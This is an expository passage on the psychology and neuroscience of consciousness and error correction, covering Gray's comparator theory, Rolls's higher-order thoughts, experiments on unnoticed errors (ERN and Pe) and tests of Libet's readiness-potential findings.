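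As an account of error correction, the model is most detailed about how supervision changes an action. It includes monitoring, which presumably involves some comparison with a goal, but Norman and Shallice did not describe how the comparison works. They also did not claim that awareness follows a commitment to act, since most supervision takes place before an action is selected. They called the supervised mode "deliberate conscious control", which assumes that the control needs awareness. But they recognised that awareness can occur without such control. For example, a skilled athlete may concentrate on her opponent and be fully aware of hitting the ball, but let the stroke run automatically.

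### Gray's late error detector

Gray made the lateness of awareness central to his theory of consciousness, which he published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1995 and expanded in *Consciousness: Creeping Up on the Hard Problem* (2004). In his earlier theory of anxiety, the hippocampus and connected regions form a comparator that predicts what will happen next, checks the prediction against sensory input, and interrupts behaviour if the two differ. In 1995 he proposed that the contents of consciousness are the outputs of this comparator. He located the comparison in the subicular area, which adjoins the hippocampus.

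*Consciousness*, Dempsey's 2005 review of Gray's book, explains Gray's reasoning. Unconscious control systems adjust our movements within tens of milliseconds, but conscious experience takes several hundred, so it comes too late to guide fast actions. Unexpected events are especially likely to become conscious. Gray concluded that "consciousness acts as a late error detector". It allows a "second look" at something that has just gone wrong, one or two hundred milliseconds after the person could first have responded.

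Gray often used tennis as an example. Suppose a player faces an opponent who has learned a new serve that bounces unusually high. In Gray's theory, the sequence would be as follows:

1. From earlier serves and the server's movements, the player's brain predicts where the ball will go and how high it will bounce, and prepares a stroke to match.
2. The ball comes over the net, and unconscious control systems guide her arm towards the predicted position.
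3. The ball bounces higher than predicted. The comparator detects the mismatch, but the racket is already moving, and the ball hits the frame and flies out.
4. A moment later she consciously sees the high bounce, feels the jolt in her hand and hears the wrong sound.
5. Other unconscious systems use this experience to adjust their settings. For the next serve she stands further back and swings higher.

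Gray claimed that the benefit of consciousness is the correction in the last step. He applied the same reasoning to pain, which typically arrives after the hand has pulled back from a hot pan and makes the person less likely to touch the pan again.

The fourth step also suggests a use for a conscious display. The bounce, the jolt and the sound come through different senses, and the system that controls the arm may have access to only some of them. According to Closer To Truth, Gray thought of conscious experience as a single model of the world in which mismatches become available across the senses. Some unconscious systems build the model and others use it. He compared it to a sketch of a scene, which can help someone who consults it later but cannot do anything itself. On this account, conscious experience can neither start nor stop an action, and it is the unconscious comparator that interrupts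 what a person is doing when there is a mismatch.

If consciousness were only an error detector, it would not need to include things that are going well, yet much of what people experience is neither surprising nor wrong. *The homunculus at home*, one of the 1995 commentaries, pointed out that matches and mismatches are equally prominent in consciousness in Gray's original theory. A match may show, for example, that someone is getting closer to a reward. Rival theories held that novelty and difficulty in particular call for conscious thought. Gray's 2004 version was narrower, but it still included useful feedback about a movement in progress as well as unexpected events. On this view, consciousness monitors how things are going, and errors are the most important case.

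### How late the display is

The theory depends on awareness being slow, and Gray's estimates of the delay between a stimulus and awareness of it varied. Velmans (1995) objected in *The Limits of Neurophysiological Models of Consciousness* that Gray had put the delay at about 50 milliseconds, when converging evidence suggested that roughly the first 200 milliseconds of processing are unconscious. The longer delay supports the idea of a late detector, because with a delay of only 50 milliseconds, awareness could guide many ordinary movements while they were happening. By 2004 Gray was using about a quarter of a second for vision. He also cited evidence that the visual pathway that guides the hand is partly separate from the one that produces visual experience.

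Even with the longer delay, the tennis example supports less than Gray claimed. According to Dempsey, Gray held that a player returns a serve before she is conscious of it. A serve at 180 km/h travels 50 metres per second, so it takes about half a second to cover the 24 metres between the baselines, even if it loses no speed. If awareness takes a quarter of a second, the player is conscious of the ball leaving her opponent's racket about a quarter of a second before she hits it, though that may well be too late for awareness to start the stroke.

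*Consciousness*, Bacrac's 2004 review of the same book, describes the more striking finding that good players judge the direction of a fast serve before the ball has left the racket. This doesn't depend on awareness being slow, since the ball is not yet in flight. The player must be using the server's movements, which she may have been conscious of for some time.

Gray treated Libet's results on intention as another case of the same slowness. He wrote that people take decisions long before they are aware of having taken them, which goes beyond what Libet measured. The wish to move is also hard to explain if consciousness is an error detector. The students in Libet's experiment reported the wish before the muscle became active, when there was no movement to compare with a prediction and nothing had gone wrong. Gray could have classed the wish as feedback about a motor program already under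 way, but then it would become conscious for reasons unrelated to error. And if conscious experience cannot stop an action, as in the comparison with a sketch, it cannot veto one as Libet proposed.

### Whether a comparator needs experience

The main objection to Gray is that a brain, or a machine such as a car's cruise control, can detect a mismatch and act on it without experiencing anything. *Consciousness beyond the comparator*, another of the 1995 commentaries, concluded that Gray's model fails because comparison is not sufficient for consciousness. Gray could answer that he was describing one particular comparator in the brain, but he would then have to explain how it differs from comparators that work without consciousness.

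Dennett (1995), in *Overworking the Hippocampus*, argued that no single brain region, including Gray's comparator, can be the place where information becomes conscious. He was willing to assume that the comparator exists and signals whether the present pattern of activity is familiar. But he argued that it can respond only to the pattern's physical features, and that understanding what the pattern means takes many parts of the brain. Dennett also mentioned Libet's simpler objection to Gray that, if the subicular area produces consciousness, destroying it should severely impair conscious experience. Gray himself described this prediction as "apparently false".

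This evidence counts against Gray's choice of location, but the idea of late error detection could still be correct if the anatomy is different. *Septohippocampal comparator*, also from 1995, suggested instead that the comparator might boost the activity of novel information and so help it enter consciousness. That would explain why people notice surprises, but not what noticing them does. In the tennis example, the mismatch could cause both the player's surprise and her better position for the next serve, without the surprise affecting her position.

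Velmans extended the objection, arguing that any function proposed for consciousness can be described as information processing, and that the description then works without mentioning consciousness. He applied this to his own proposal too, that consciousness is most closely linked to spreading selected information through the brain. Gray had suggested a second function for consciousness besides error detection, which was to smooth the jerky signals from the eyes. Bacrac similarly argued that both functions would be just as useful to an animal if its brain carried them out unconsciously.

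The idea of a shared display offers a possible defence, because the systems that need to learn from an error may not have access to one another's information. But Gray also believed that the brain combines features from different sources into whole objects before they reach awareness. If it can do that, it is not obvious why it would need experience to combine the sight of a high bounce with a jolt in the hand.

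Gray replied with the argument from natural selection, which epiphenomenalists already had an answer to, and with the examples of language, science and the appreciation of beauty. Language and science depend on people agreeing about what they perceive, and he held that this agreement must rely on conscious perception. When people admire a painting, they seem to respond to the experience itself. Bacrac replied that since Gray attributed those experiences to brain activity, that activity might also account for the appreciation. The examples also don't cover animals that lack language and science, some of which Gray thought were conscious.

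*No easy answers to hard or easy questions* (Gray, 2001) said most directly that no one knows what makes conscious experience necessary for information processing or behaviour. Gray used timing to argue that awareness follows the first response, his work on the hippocampus to argue that the brain makes a comparison, and examples such as pain to argue that the result of that comparison changes later behaviour. The most important point in his theory, that this change needs awareness itself, remained an assumption.

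Dempsey thought that Gray could have closed the gap by accepting that conscious experiences are brain processes and so have the same effects. Dempsey argued that the theory needs some such step, because late error detection presupposes that experiences can cause things. Gray rejected the identity as a "pious hope" until someone could explain why brain activity should feel like anything. He also rejected functionalism, the view that an experience consists in the function a state performs, partly because of synaesthesia, in which some people see colours when they hear words. The same experience of red can then come from hearing or from sight, and Gray took this to show that experience and function can vary independently. But if they can, it is harder to argue that detecting errors requires experience.

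Dempsey's solution lets experience have effects, but it doesn't establish which brain processes are conscious, or whether the ones that correct errors are among them. Answering these questions requires experiments that compare errors people notice with errors they miss. *Detecting and correcting partial errors* describes corrections made within a single response, without conscious access. These count against the view that all correction needs awareness, but Gray's main claim was about what people do the next time.

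### Rolls and the faulty step in a plan

Late awareness is less of a problem if what needs correcting is a plan that takes hours or days. Rolls first published his theory in the 1990s and restates it in *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness* (2020) as the higher-order syntactic thought theory. A higher-order thought is a thought about another thought, such as "I was wrong to think she would call." Rolls uses "syntactic" to mean that the brain combines symbols according to rules, as in a sentence, though the symbols need not be words.

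Rolls begins with the many ways the brain can produce an action. Habits and learned responses to reward can lead to action without awareness, and people can drive for a short time while thinking about something else. A separate route lets them plan several steps ahead by reasoning about what would happen if they took different actions. In his example, one person's action should prompt a second person to act, which should allow a third to do something. If the third person cannot do it, a step went wrong, but the failure alone is not enough to identify which one. Researchers who train neural networks face a similar difficulty, called the credit assignment problem, in working out which of many connections contributed to a wrong output.

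A tenant with a leaking pipe, for example, texts her landlord, expecting him to leave a key with the neighbour so that the plumber can get in while she is at work. When she comes home, the pipe is still leaking. If each of the three steps could be carried out in four ways, she would have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible plans, and trying them at random could take weeks. Instead, she reviews her reasoning. The plumber left a card, so he came. The neighbour was at home all day but had no key. The weak point was her belief that the landlord would read the message, so the next day she phones him and keeps the rest of the plan.

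Rolls argues that the ability to examine one's own reasoning evolved because it corrects plans that people use only once. Learning by trial and error needs many repetitions, which a one-off plan does not provide. This is a good argument that the ability is useful. Rolls also explains more clearly than Gray how a person gets from knowing that something went wrong to knowing what to change.

The theory fits with Libet's delay, although Rolls's argument for it does not depend on the readiness potential. Bending a wrist at an arbitrary moment needs no multi-step plan, so one of the unconscious routes could start the movement, and awareness could follow. Rolls also suggests why awareness should need more neural activity than a quick response does. Step-by-step reasoning is slow and handles one line of thought at a time, so only signals that are unlikely to be noise should interrupt it. When faces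 were shown for 16 milliseconds and immediately followed by a masking image, people did not consciously see them but still identified them better than chance. In macaques, such brief faces made neurons in the visual part of the temporal lobe fire for about 30 milliseconds. With a 20-millisecond delay before the mask, the neurons fired for about 50 milliseconds, and people were more likely to see the face.

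People who become aware of an action only afterwards can also be wrong about why they did it. Rolls cites patients whose surgeons had cut the connections between the two halves of the brain. When the half without speech produced an action, the patient might give a fluent explanation that had nothing to do with the action's real cause. Rolls suggests that healthy people may sometimes do the same. This is a problem for correction as well as self-knowledge, because someone who misidentifies the reason for a mistake is likely to change the wrong thing.

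Rolls argues in detail that higher-order thoughts compare a plan with its outcome and change it, but he gives much less support for the claim that this requires subjective experience. He finds it implausible that a system whose symbols refer to things in the world could think about its own thoughts in this way without it feeling like something, and he offers no further argument to those who don't share this intuition. Rolls also holds that causes operate within a level of description and not between levels. In a computer, one step of the program leads to the next and one state of the hardware leads to the next, but neither level acts on the other. He therefore attributes the correction of plans to the computation and not to the experience that accompanies it. On this view, experience is a sign that the error-correcting process is running, though it may have effects at its own level.

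Rolls also mentions patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex who perform an action while saying that they should not be doing it. They can apparently recognise and report the mistake, but being aware of it is not enough for them to correct it. In Norman and Shallice's terms, the monitoring still works but no longer changes the activation of the schema.

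## Correcting errors with and without awareness, experiments since 1991

The patients Rolls described knew they were making a mistake and made it anyway. Healthy people, by contrast, often correct a mistake before they notice it, or without ever noticing it. These cases test the hardest of the four conditions for an error-correcting layer, which is that the correction needs awareness itself.

### Corrections during a movement

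*Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness* (Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod, 1991) compared how soon people redirect a reaching hand when its target moves with how soon they notice the move. Participants reached to grasp an object, which sometimes changed position just as the hand started moving. They had to adjust their reach and call out "Tah!" when they became aware of the change.

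The hand reached its peak acceleration after 120 milliseconds when the object stayed where it was, but after 107 milliseconds when the object moved, so the hand was already responding by then. People called out 420 milliseconds after the object moved, 313 milliseconds after this first sign of a correction. Doing both tasks at once did not cause the delay, since people called out just as late when they were not reaching, and their hands adjusted just as early when they did not have to call out.

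The 313 milliseconds include the time needed to say a syllable, so the gap between correction and awareness must be shorter. If speaking took 200 milliseconds, for example, awareness would have come at 220 milliseconds, about 113 milliseconds after the hand began to adjust. If awareness came as early as the correction, people took more than 300 milliseconds to say a syllable they had ready, which seems too long. The start of the correction therefore probably did not depend on awareness, though awareness may have influenced the rest of the movement.

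In an experiment reported in 1986, Melvyn Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc moved a target while people's eyes were jumping towards it, when people tend not to notice such changes. The participants did not notice the move at all, but their hands went to the target's new position.

A research group in Lyon asked in 2000 whether people can prevent these corrections. Participants pointed quickly at a green dot on a touch screen, and in a fifth of the trials the dot jumped sideways as the finger started moving. The researchers told six people to follow the dot if it jumped and six others to stop moving. Each group made 4,800 movements.

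In the group that had to stop, the finger still landed at the dot's new position in 9 per cent of the jump trials, or about 86 times. The participants realised what they had done and were frustrated by it. In movements lasting between 200 and 240 milliseconds, both groups corrected equally often despite their opposite instructions. The instruction made a difference only in longer movements, and beyond about 300 milliseconds the unwanted corrections disappeared.

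Two further groups saw a green and a red dot together and had to point at the green one. Sometimes the dots swapped colours, so the target changed position although neither dot moved. The group told to stop when this happened made no unwanted corrections, and the group told to follow the green dot could do so only by taking longer. The fast system therefore responds to a jump but not to a rule such as "point at the green one".

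The Lyon group also tested a 29-year-old woman, I.G., after a stroke had damaged the posterior parietal cortex on both sides of her brain. She saw the jumps and could say which way the dot had gone, and she could stop her hand about as quickly as healthy people. But she made no unwanted corrections, and when she had to follow the dot, most of her corrections were slow. She said stopping was easier because she had to work out where the dot had gone before she could change direction. She had largely lost the fast correction that Goodale's participants made without noticing that the target had moved.

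In the Lyon experiment, the people who could not stop were aware of the jump. The experiment therefore shows that a correction can happen against someone's intention, but not that it can happen without awareness. The fast system's adjustment was correct in that it brought the finger closer to the dot, but it was an error under the instruction to stop. Slower control prevented this error when there was time, much as Norman and Shallice's supervisory system overrides a habit. The Lyon group did not test whether this slower control needs awareness.

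### Typists who slow down after errors they do not report

In 2010 the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had skilled typists copy words while a computer displayed their typing. The computer sometimes corrected a mistake or inserted one into a word that the typist had typed correctly. When asked about errors, the typists took credit for the computer's corrections and accepted blame for the mistakes it had inserted. But their typing slowed down after their own mistakes, even if the computer had corrected them, and did not slow down after inserted ones.

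If a typist types "tavle" but the screen shows "table", she says she typed the word correctly, but her typing slows as it does after any other slip. Some process must have detected the wrong keystroke without relying on the screen or on what she later believes. Logan and Crump concluded that typists have two ways of detecting errors, one based on their keystrokes and the other on what appears on the screen.

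The typists gave their reports after seeing the altered word, so a typist might briefly have felt her finger hit the wrong key and then trusted the screen. The slowing doesn't depend on her final judgement, but it could still depend on a moment of awareness that she discounted or forgot.

### Two brain signals that follow an error

Researchers can also use EEG to look for error detection without relying on what people say. In the early 1990s, they found two signals that follow wrong responses. The error-related negativity (ERN) is a sharp negative wave over the front and middle of the head that peaks within about 100 milliseconds of the response. The error positivity (Pe) is a slower positive wave, usually strongest further back, that appears roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the response. As with the readiness potential, researchers average many trials to see these signals, but here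 they can use correct responses as a natural comparison, subtracting their average from the average for wrong responses.

The ERN can begin as soon as the muscle that makes the wrong response becomes active. This is too early for feedback from the movement to have reached the brain, so the brain must be using information about the command it sent to the muscle. On the most common account, a comparator checks a copy of this command against the response that the stimulus called for. The brain can detect a mistake almost at once because it continues to process the stimulus after a hasty response has begun.

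Michael Falkenstein and his colleagues suggested in 1991 that the ERN reflects a mismatch that may be unconscious, and that the Pe reflects a conscious evaluation of the error. Later studies supported this indirectly. In one, people sometimes briefly activated the muscles of the wrong hand, too weakly to press the key, and then responded correctly with the other hand. An ERN but no Pe followed these partial errors. In another, hypnosis nearly abolished the Pe in highly suggestible people and left the ERN unchanged. People in these two studies did not report after each trial whether they had noticed an error. Such reports would have been little use in an ordinary task, because people nearly always notice when they press the wrong key.

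Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, used eye movements because people often fail to notice errors in them. Fifteen students in Amsterdam each completed 800 trials. A white circle appeared briefly to one side of the screen's centre, and the student had to look at the opposite side as fast as possible. A sudden circle attracts the eyes, so people often glance towards it before looking away. A second after the circle appeared, a cross showed the student where she should be looking. She pressed the space bar if she thought she had first looked the wrong way.

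The students looked the wrong way in 18.6 per cent of the trials and missed 60 per cent of these errors. They rarely reported an error when they had made none.

| | Errors they noticed | Errors they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all trials | 7.4% | 11.2% |
| Average size of the wrong movement | 8.7° | 7.8° |
| Average time before the eyes turned back | 314 ms | 200 ms |
| ERN | Present | Present, with no reliable difference in size |
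| Pe | Large | Much smaller |
| Average reaction time in the next trial, if correct | 349 ms | 321 ms |

The eyes turned back after about 97 per cent of the errors, so people can make this correction without noticing the mistake. The ERN also appeared whether or not the student noticed the error, but the Pe was much larger when she did. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues concluded that the brain has two monitoring processes and that only the later one is linked to awareness. They suggested that the small Pe after missed errors might come from trials in which students half noticed the error and decided not to report it.

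The students' eyes turned back sooner after errors they did not notice. A quick correction might leave less to notice, in which case the correction would affect awareness rather than the reverse. But correction times for noticed and unnoticed errors overlapped considerably, so speed alone cannot explain which errors the students noticed. Other researchers had suggested that attention sometimes goes straight to the correct side while the eyes go the wrong way. The students would then experience a correct movement, and only their eyes would need to turn back. If attention also went to the wrong side, it would have to turn back too, which would take longer and make the error easier to notice.

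### Greater caution after an error

The last row of the table bears most directly on Gray's claim that awareness of an error improves what people do next. The students' reaction times averaged 323 milliseconds over all correct trials. They responded 26 milliseconds more slowly than that after errors they had noticed, but did not slow down after errors they had missed. Since the ERN was about equally large in both cases, it cannot explain why they slowed down only after noticed errors.

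Something other than awareness may have made the students more careful, because the errors they noticed were also larger on average and their eyes took longer to turn back. They also pressed the space bar after every error they noticed but not after those they missed, so the key press itself might have slowed the next eye movement. To separate these explanations, researchers would need trials in which people press the bar without having noticed an error. Trials in which students reported an error after a correct movement would qualify, but these made up only 1.5 per cent of the total.

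Logan and Crump's typists slowed down after errors they did not report, which seems to contradict this result. But a skilled typist makes the next keystroke a fraction of a second after a slip, while the students made their next eye movement about three seconds later. Awareness may be needed for greater caution a few seconds after an error but not for a brief interruption of a running sequence. The tasks also differ in what people could perceive. A typist can feel which key she has hit even if the screen shows another letter, but people feel little when they move their eyes quickly.

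### Errors about digits that people do not see

In 2013 Lucie Charles, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues published a result that appeared to contradict the finding that an ERN follows unnoticed errors. Thirteen people saw a digit for 16 milliseconds and had to decide at once whether it was larger or smaller than 5. Letters appeared around the digit's position 16 to 100 milliseconds after the digit and often made the digit impossible to see. If a participant took longer than 550 milliseconds to press a key, an unpleasant sound followed. Participants then reported whether they had seen the digit and whether they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

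Errors produced an ERN when people had seen the digit but not when they hadn't, even when the display was physically the same. With unseen digits, people's key presses were no better than guesses, but their judgements of whether they had made an error were better than chance. This may be because a little more information reached the brain after the hurried key press. In a second experiment without time pressure, both the key presses and the judgements were better than chance.

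In *Decoding the Dynamics of Action, Intention, and Error Detection*, Charles, King and Dehaene tested a model to explain the missing ERN. In the model, two routes lead from the stimulus to the response. A fast unconscious route links visual input directly to a movement, while a slower conscious route applies the instructions to work out which key to press. Both gather evidence at the same time, and the first to reach its threshold triggers the response. Under time pressure, this is often the fast route. If the slower route then arrives at a different answer, the mismatch signals an error.

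The model predicts that the brain represents the required response separately from the actual one only if the person has seen the digit. In 2014, Charles and colleagues published a test of this prediction that used the brain recordings from the earlier experiment. They trained pattern-recognition software to sort trials into two categories, then tested it on trials it had not been trained on. This required at least 20 errors with each hand from each participant, and only six of the 13 had made enough.

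The software could identify where the digit had appeared and which hand the person had used, whether or not the person had seen the digit. In all six people, it could also identify the required response and whether the actual response was right or wrong when they had seen the digit. When they hadn't, it could not identify the required response, and it distinguished right from wrong responses better than chance in only one person. When the digit had been seen, information about the actual response appeared in the recordings 150 to 100 milliseconds before the key press, and information about the required response appeared 50 milliseconds later. Information about the error followed in the last 50 milliseconds before the press and was clearest about 250 milliseconds after it, at the time of the Pe.

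The model also predicts that the signs of an error should be strongest when the two representations clearly disagree. For each trial, Charles and colleagues took the software's probability that the person had pressed the right-hand key and subtracted the probability for the left-hand key. They did the same for the required response and multiplied the two results. Suppose the software gives a probability of 0.9 that the person pressed the right-hand key and 0.2 that she should have done so:

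(0.9 − 0.1) × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.48

The negative product indicates a mismatch. If the recording contains no information about the required response, the second bracket is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the product is zero however clear the key press was. In all six people, the software was more likely to classify a trial as an error when the product was more negative. If there were no relation, the chance of all six showing this pattern would be 1 in 2⁶ = 64, which is the reported probability of 0.016.

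This correlation is weaker evidence that the brain compares the actual and required responses than it may seem. A response is wrong exactly when the two differ. If the software can identify the actual response, the required response and the error better than chance, the product and the error estimate will tend to agree even if the brain doesn't compare the responses. Charles and colleagues' prediction about timing avoids this problem. If the brain does compare them, information about an error should become available only after information about both responses, so its timing should depend on whichever comes later. The timing followed this pattern across the group, though not reliably in any single participant.

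Trials in which people pressed the wrong key matter most for the model, because the required and actual responses differ only in those trials. When Charles and colleagues looked at errors alone, the software did not identify the required response better than chance over the whole trial. In three of the six people, it did so between about 430 and 530 milliseconds after the digit appeared, but the average key press came at about 365 milliseconds. The brain may therefore represent the correct answer while the person is pressing the wrong key, but the evidence from actual errors is thin and comes mostly from after the press.

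### Missing the stimulus and missing the error

The two sets of results are compatible, because being unaware of a stimulus is different from being unaware of an error. The students in Amsterdam saw the circle and knew that they should look away from it, but often did not notice that their eyes had gone the wrong way. Charles's participants could tell which key they had pressed, but when they had not seen the digit, they did not know which key was correct. A comparator detects errors by comparing the actual response with the required one. In the eye-movement task it had information about both, even when the person missed the error, but with an unseen digit it had no information about the required response.

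Nieuwenhuis and colleagues had made a similar point in 2001 about an experiment with hard-to-read letters, in which the ERN depended on how sure people were that they had made an error. Nieuwenhuis's group argued that this need not mean the ERN reflects awareness. Someone who misreads a letter lacks the information needed to identify the error, so one would expect a small ERN.

If this explanation is right, people should also be able to notice an error without an ERN when they can tell that a response is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, someone who adds two even numbers and gets an odd total knows there is a mistake before working out the correct sum. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) created such a situation in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error-Related Negativity*. Participants saw a row of seven letters, with a target in the middle and three identical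 letters on each side, and pressed one of three keys to classify the target. The outer letters always belonged to a different key from the target, and participants knew that responding to them was always an error. In a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the target, so participants could know that they had responded to the outer letters by mistake, but not which key would have been right.

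After each response, participants said whether it was correct, wrong or impossible to judge. Of the 33 people tested, 21 reported enough mistaken responses to the outer letters for the researchers to analyse. They noticed 82 per cent of these errors when there was no target and 84 per cent when there was one. With a visible target, the errors produced an error-related negativity (ERN) of 1.25 millionths of a volt. Without a target, the difference from correct trials was 0.08 millionths of a volt, too small to distinguish from zero, but the error positivity (Pe) was nearly as large as usual.

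The absence of an ERN depends partly on which correct trials are used for comparison. No response could be correct without a target, so Dumsky and colleagues had to use correct trials in which the target had been visible, and they chose those with a short display. When they used trials with a longer display instead, they found a small but statistically significant negative difference, which they attributed to differences between the two sets of correct trials. On trials without a target, the signal was the same after errors that people noticed as after responses they could not judge, which supports that explanation.

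The ERN therefore depends on whether the correct response is available, and not on whether the person notices the error:

| Situation | Correct response available | Person notices the error | ERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes go towards a visible circle, and the person notices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eyes go towards a visible circle, and the person does not notice | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrong key for a digit that the person saw | Yes | Usually | Yes |
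| Wrong key for a digit that the person did not see | No | Slightly better than chance | No |
| Response to the outer letters when there is no target | No | Usually | No |

In every case with an ERN, people consciously saw the stimulus that indicated the correct response. The comparison may require conscious perception of that stimulus, as Charles and colleagues hold, or it may only require enough information about the correct response, even if the person did not consciously see the stimulus. To separate these possibilities, they looked at trials in which the letters always followed the digit after 33 milliseconds. Four people had enough trials of both kinds, with the digit seen and with it missed, to be analyzed. Again the software could identify the required response only on trials in which the person had seen the digit. Differences in the display cannot explain this result, but the brain's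 response to the same display varies from one trial to the next. A stronger response could both make the digit visible and supply the information required for the comparison.

### What the brain can do with unseen information

The brain cannot work out the correct response to an unseen digit, even though unconscious processing can do a good deal. In his February 2026 lecture *Profondeur et limites du traitement non-conscient*, Dehaene reviewed evidence that it extends to meaning, grammar and approximate arithmetic. In a 2011 experiment, people judged whether four visible digits added up to more than 20, and four unseen digits influenced their answers. Unseen words can also combine. An unseen "happy" before "war" produces a brain wave typical of words that do not fit together, and an unseen "not" or "very" before "happy" changes that wave.

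Some processing continues even under anaesthesia. Dehaene described a 2025 study of cells in the hippocampus of patients who heard short stories during brain surgery. The activity of many cells depended on the meaning of the word being heard, and partly on the words before and after it. The researchers took the effect of the next word as a sign that the cells were predicting it. If so, an unconscious brain would do part of the job Gray gave to his comparator, though in a neighbouring region. Dehaene was not sure the cells were predicting, because adjacent words in a story are related, so a cell that responds to one word will seem to anticipate the next.

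Unconscious processing is more limited when the brain has to hold information for longer or use it in several steps. In a 2018 experiment, people read sentences in which the final verb did not fit the subject, such as a dog that boils. When they could see the whole sentence, the brain registered the mismatch however many words separated the subject and verb. When the subject and the words after it were invisible, the brain registered the mismatch only if there was at most one word in between. Dehaene concluded that unseen information fades quickly, while conscious information remains available for further steps. To detect an error about a digit, the brain has to identify the digit, compare it with 5, apply the rule about the keys and compare the result with the key press. Information about an unseen digit might last through the first steps but fade before the final one.

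This could also explain why Charles's participants had some idea of their errors but no ERN. Any process that gathers evidence can also register how strong the evidence is, and responses based on weak evidence are more often wrong. Such a signal might let someone judge 55 responses out of 100 correctly instead of 50, but it wouldn't reliably show which key presses need correcting. In a 2017 study that Dehaene described, patients with schizophrenia judged their errors on unseen digits as well as healthy people did. With digits they could see, they were worse at recognising their errors, and their ERN was much smaller. This supports the idea of two separate processes, though the patients may also have differed from the healthy group in other ways. Dehaene concluded that a vague sense of being right or wrong can be unconscious, but that detecting individual errors "probably" requires consciousness.

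### Which corrections people can make without awareness

The clearest cases of correction without awareness involve movements already under way. A hand can follow a target that the person did not notice moving, and the eyes can turn back from the wrong side without the person knowing they went there. In both cases, the standard for correction is simply where the hand or the eyes should end up. Typists also slow down after mistakes they do not report, but they may have briefly noticed them. People can judge their own accuracy slightly better than chance when they have not seen the stimulus, but nobody has shown that they use this ability to correct a particular response.

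In the eye-movement experiment, people were more cautious on the next trial only after errors they noticed, but the experiment did not establish that noticing caused the caution. Corrections to a change of colour followed a rule and took longer than corrections to a jump, but everyone in that experiment could see the colours, so it did not show whether such corrections need awareness. None of these experiments tested the improvements that matter most to Gray and Rolls, such as a better position for the next serve or the repair of a faulty plan. The closest result is a slowing of 26 milliseconds, but a person can become more careful without learning what to do differently.

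## Tests of Libet's two measurements, from 1999

From 1999, researchers tested both measurements Libet compared. They asked whether the onset of the readiness potential marks the start of the process that produces the movement, and whether W marks when a person first becomes aware of wanting to move.

### Whether the brain signal moves with the wish

If one event sets the time of another, the second should come early whenever the first does. John Stuart Mill described this way of looking for causes in 1843, and the psychologists Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer applied it to the readiness potential in 1999. Eight people watched a clock like Libet's and pressed a key with the left or right index finger whenever they chose. Haggard and Eimer split each person's trials into two halves, one with earlier W times and one with later, and compared the brain signals between them.

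Haggard and Eimer compared the half of trials with earlier reported wishes to move with the half with later ones. The reported times differed by 351 milliseconds between the halves. The readiness potential did not begin earlier in the early-wish trials, but the lateralized readiness potential (LRP), which shows that the brain is preparing one hand more than the other, did. The LRP began 906 milliseconds before the key press in the early-wish trials and 713 milliseconds before it in the late-wish trials. They concluded that the readiness potential does not cause the wish, but that the processes behind the LRP might.

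In some sessions people chose which hand to use in each trial, and in others they used the same hand throughout. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* explains that the choice of hand let Haggard and Eimer treat the start of the LRP as the moment when the brain began to prepare one hand's movement rather than the other's. W was almost the same in both conditions, at 353 and 355 milliseconds before the key press. If people became aware of a general intention to act before the brain had selected a hand, W should have come earlier when they still had a hand to select. In *Conscious Intention and Brain Activity*, Haggard and Libet describe the conclusion as linking awareness to the selection of a specific action rather than to the earliest start of the process. This reasoning assumes that the brain selects and prepares a movement in separate steps, one after the other.

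Even with the LRP as the starting point, brain activity came before the reported wish, but the size of the gap depended heavily on how Haggard and Eimer defined the onset. When they fitted a straight line followed by a curve and used the point where the two met, the average gap was about 455 milliseconds. When they instead used the moment when the signal rose clearly above the noise, the onset came 377 milliseconds later, leaving a gap of about 80 milliseconds.

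In *Barking up the wrong free* (2013), Schlegel, Alexander and colleagues repeated the experiment because two of the eight people had produced most of the effect. Without either of them, it would not have been statistically significant. They analysed 20 people and again found no link between W and the readiness potential, but this time the LRP did not vary with W either. It began 719 milliseconds before the key press in trials with an early wish and 851 milliseconds before it in trials with a late one. This was the reverse of the expected order, but the difference was well within chance. Two other definitions of the onset also gave no reliable difference.

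In one of six comparisons between people, those whose LRP began earlier also reported earlier wishes. Schlegel and colleagues suggest this happened because some people push the key down more slowly. Both times are measured back from the moment the key registers, so a slow press makes both look earlier. The researchers concluded that neither the readiness potential nor the LRP reflects what causes the conscious wish.

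That conclusion is too strong, because clock readings are noisy. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), in *Decoding time from space*, review an experiment in which people used such a clock to time a sound. One person's answers typically varied with a standard deviation of 111 milliseconds. Suppose that readings of a wish vary as much. If the wish always came at the same moment, splitting the trials at the median would still produce two halves that differ by about

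1.6 × 111 ≈ 178 milliseconds.

The reported times of the wish in the two halves of Schlegel's experiment differed by 221 milliseconds, but most of that difference could be reading error. On these assumptions, the real wishes differed by only about 80 milliseconds. The comparison of LRP onsets had a standard error of about 154 milliseconds, so it would probably have missed a shift of that size. Schlegel and colleagues also allow that W may be a poor measure of awareness. The experiment shows that Haggard and Eimer's result is unreliable, but it can't rule out a link between the LRP and W.

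The lack of a link between W and the readiness potential has held up better. Neuroscience News' *A Fresh Look at Free Will* describes an experiment in which Dmitry Bredikhin and colleagues found no covariation between the potential's onset and W in either of two groups. This counts against the idea that the onset determines when the wish appears, although noisy clock readings are a problem here too. The early signal could still reflect something necessary for the wish, because the delay between them could vary.

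A readiness potential can also precede a movement that a person has no conscious wish to make. In a 1990 experiment that Triggiani and colleagues review, Keller and Heckhausen asked eight people to count down from 3521 in threes and watched for small hand movements. Readiness potentials also preceded movements that people were unaware of making, though these potentials were smaller on average than those before conscious movements.

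### Predicting left or right several seconds ahead

Libet's students chose when to move, but not which hand to use. Soon, Brass and colleagues studied the choice between two hands in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008). They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. People lay in the scanner and watched letters that changed every half second. They pressed a left or right button whenever they liked, then said which letter had been on the screen when they made their choice.

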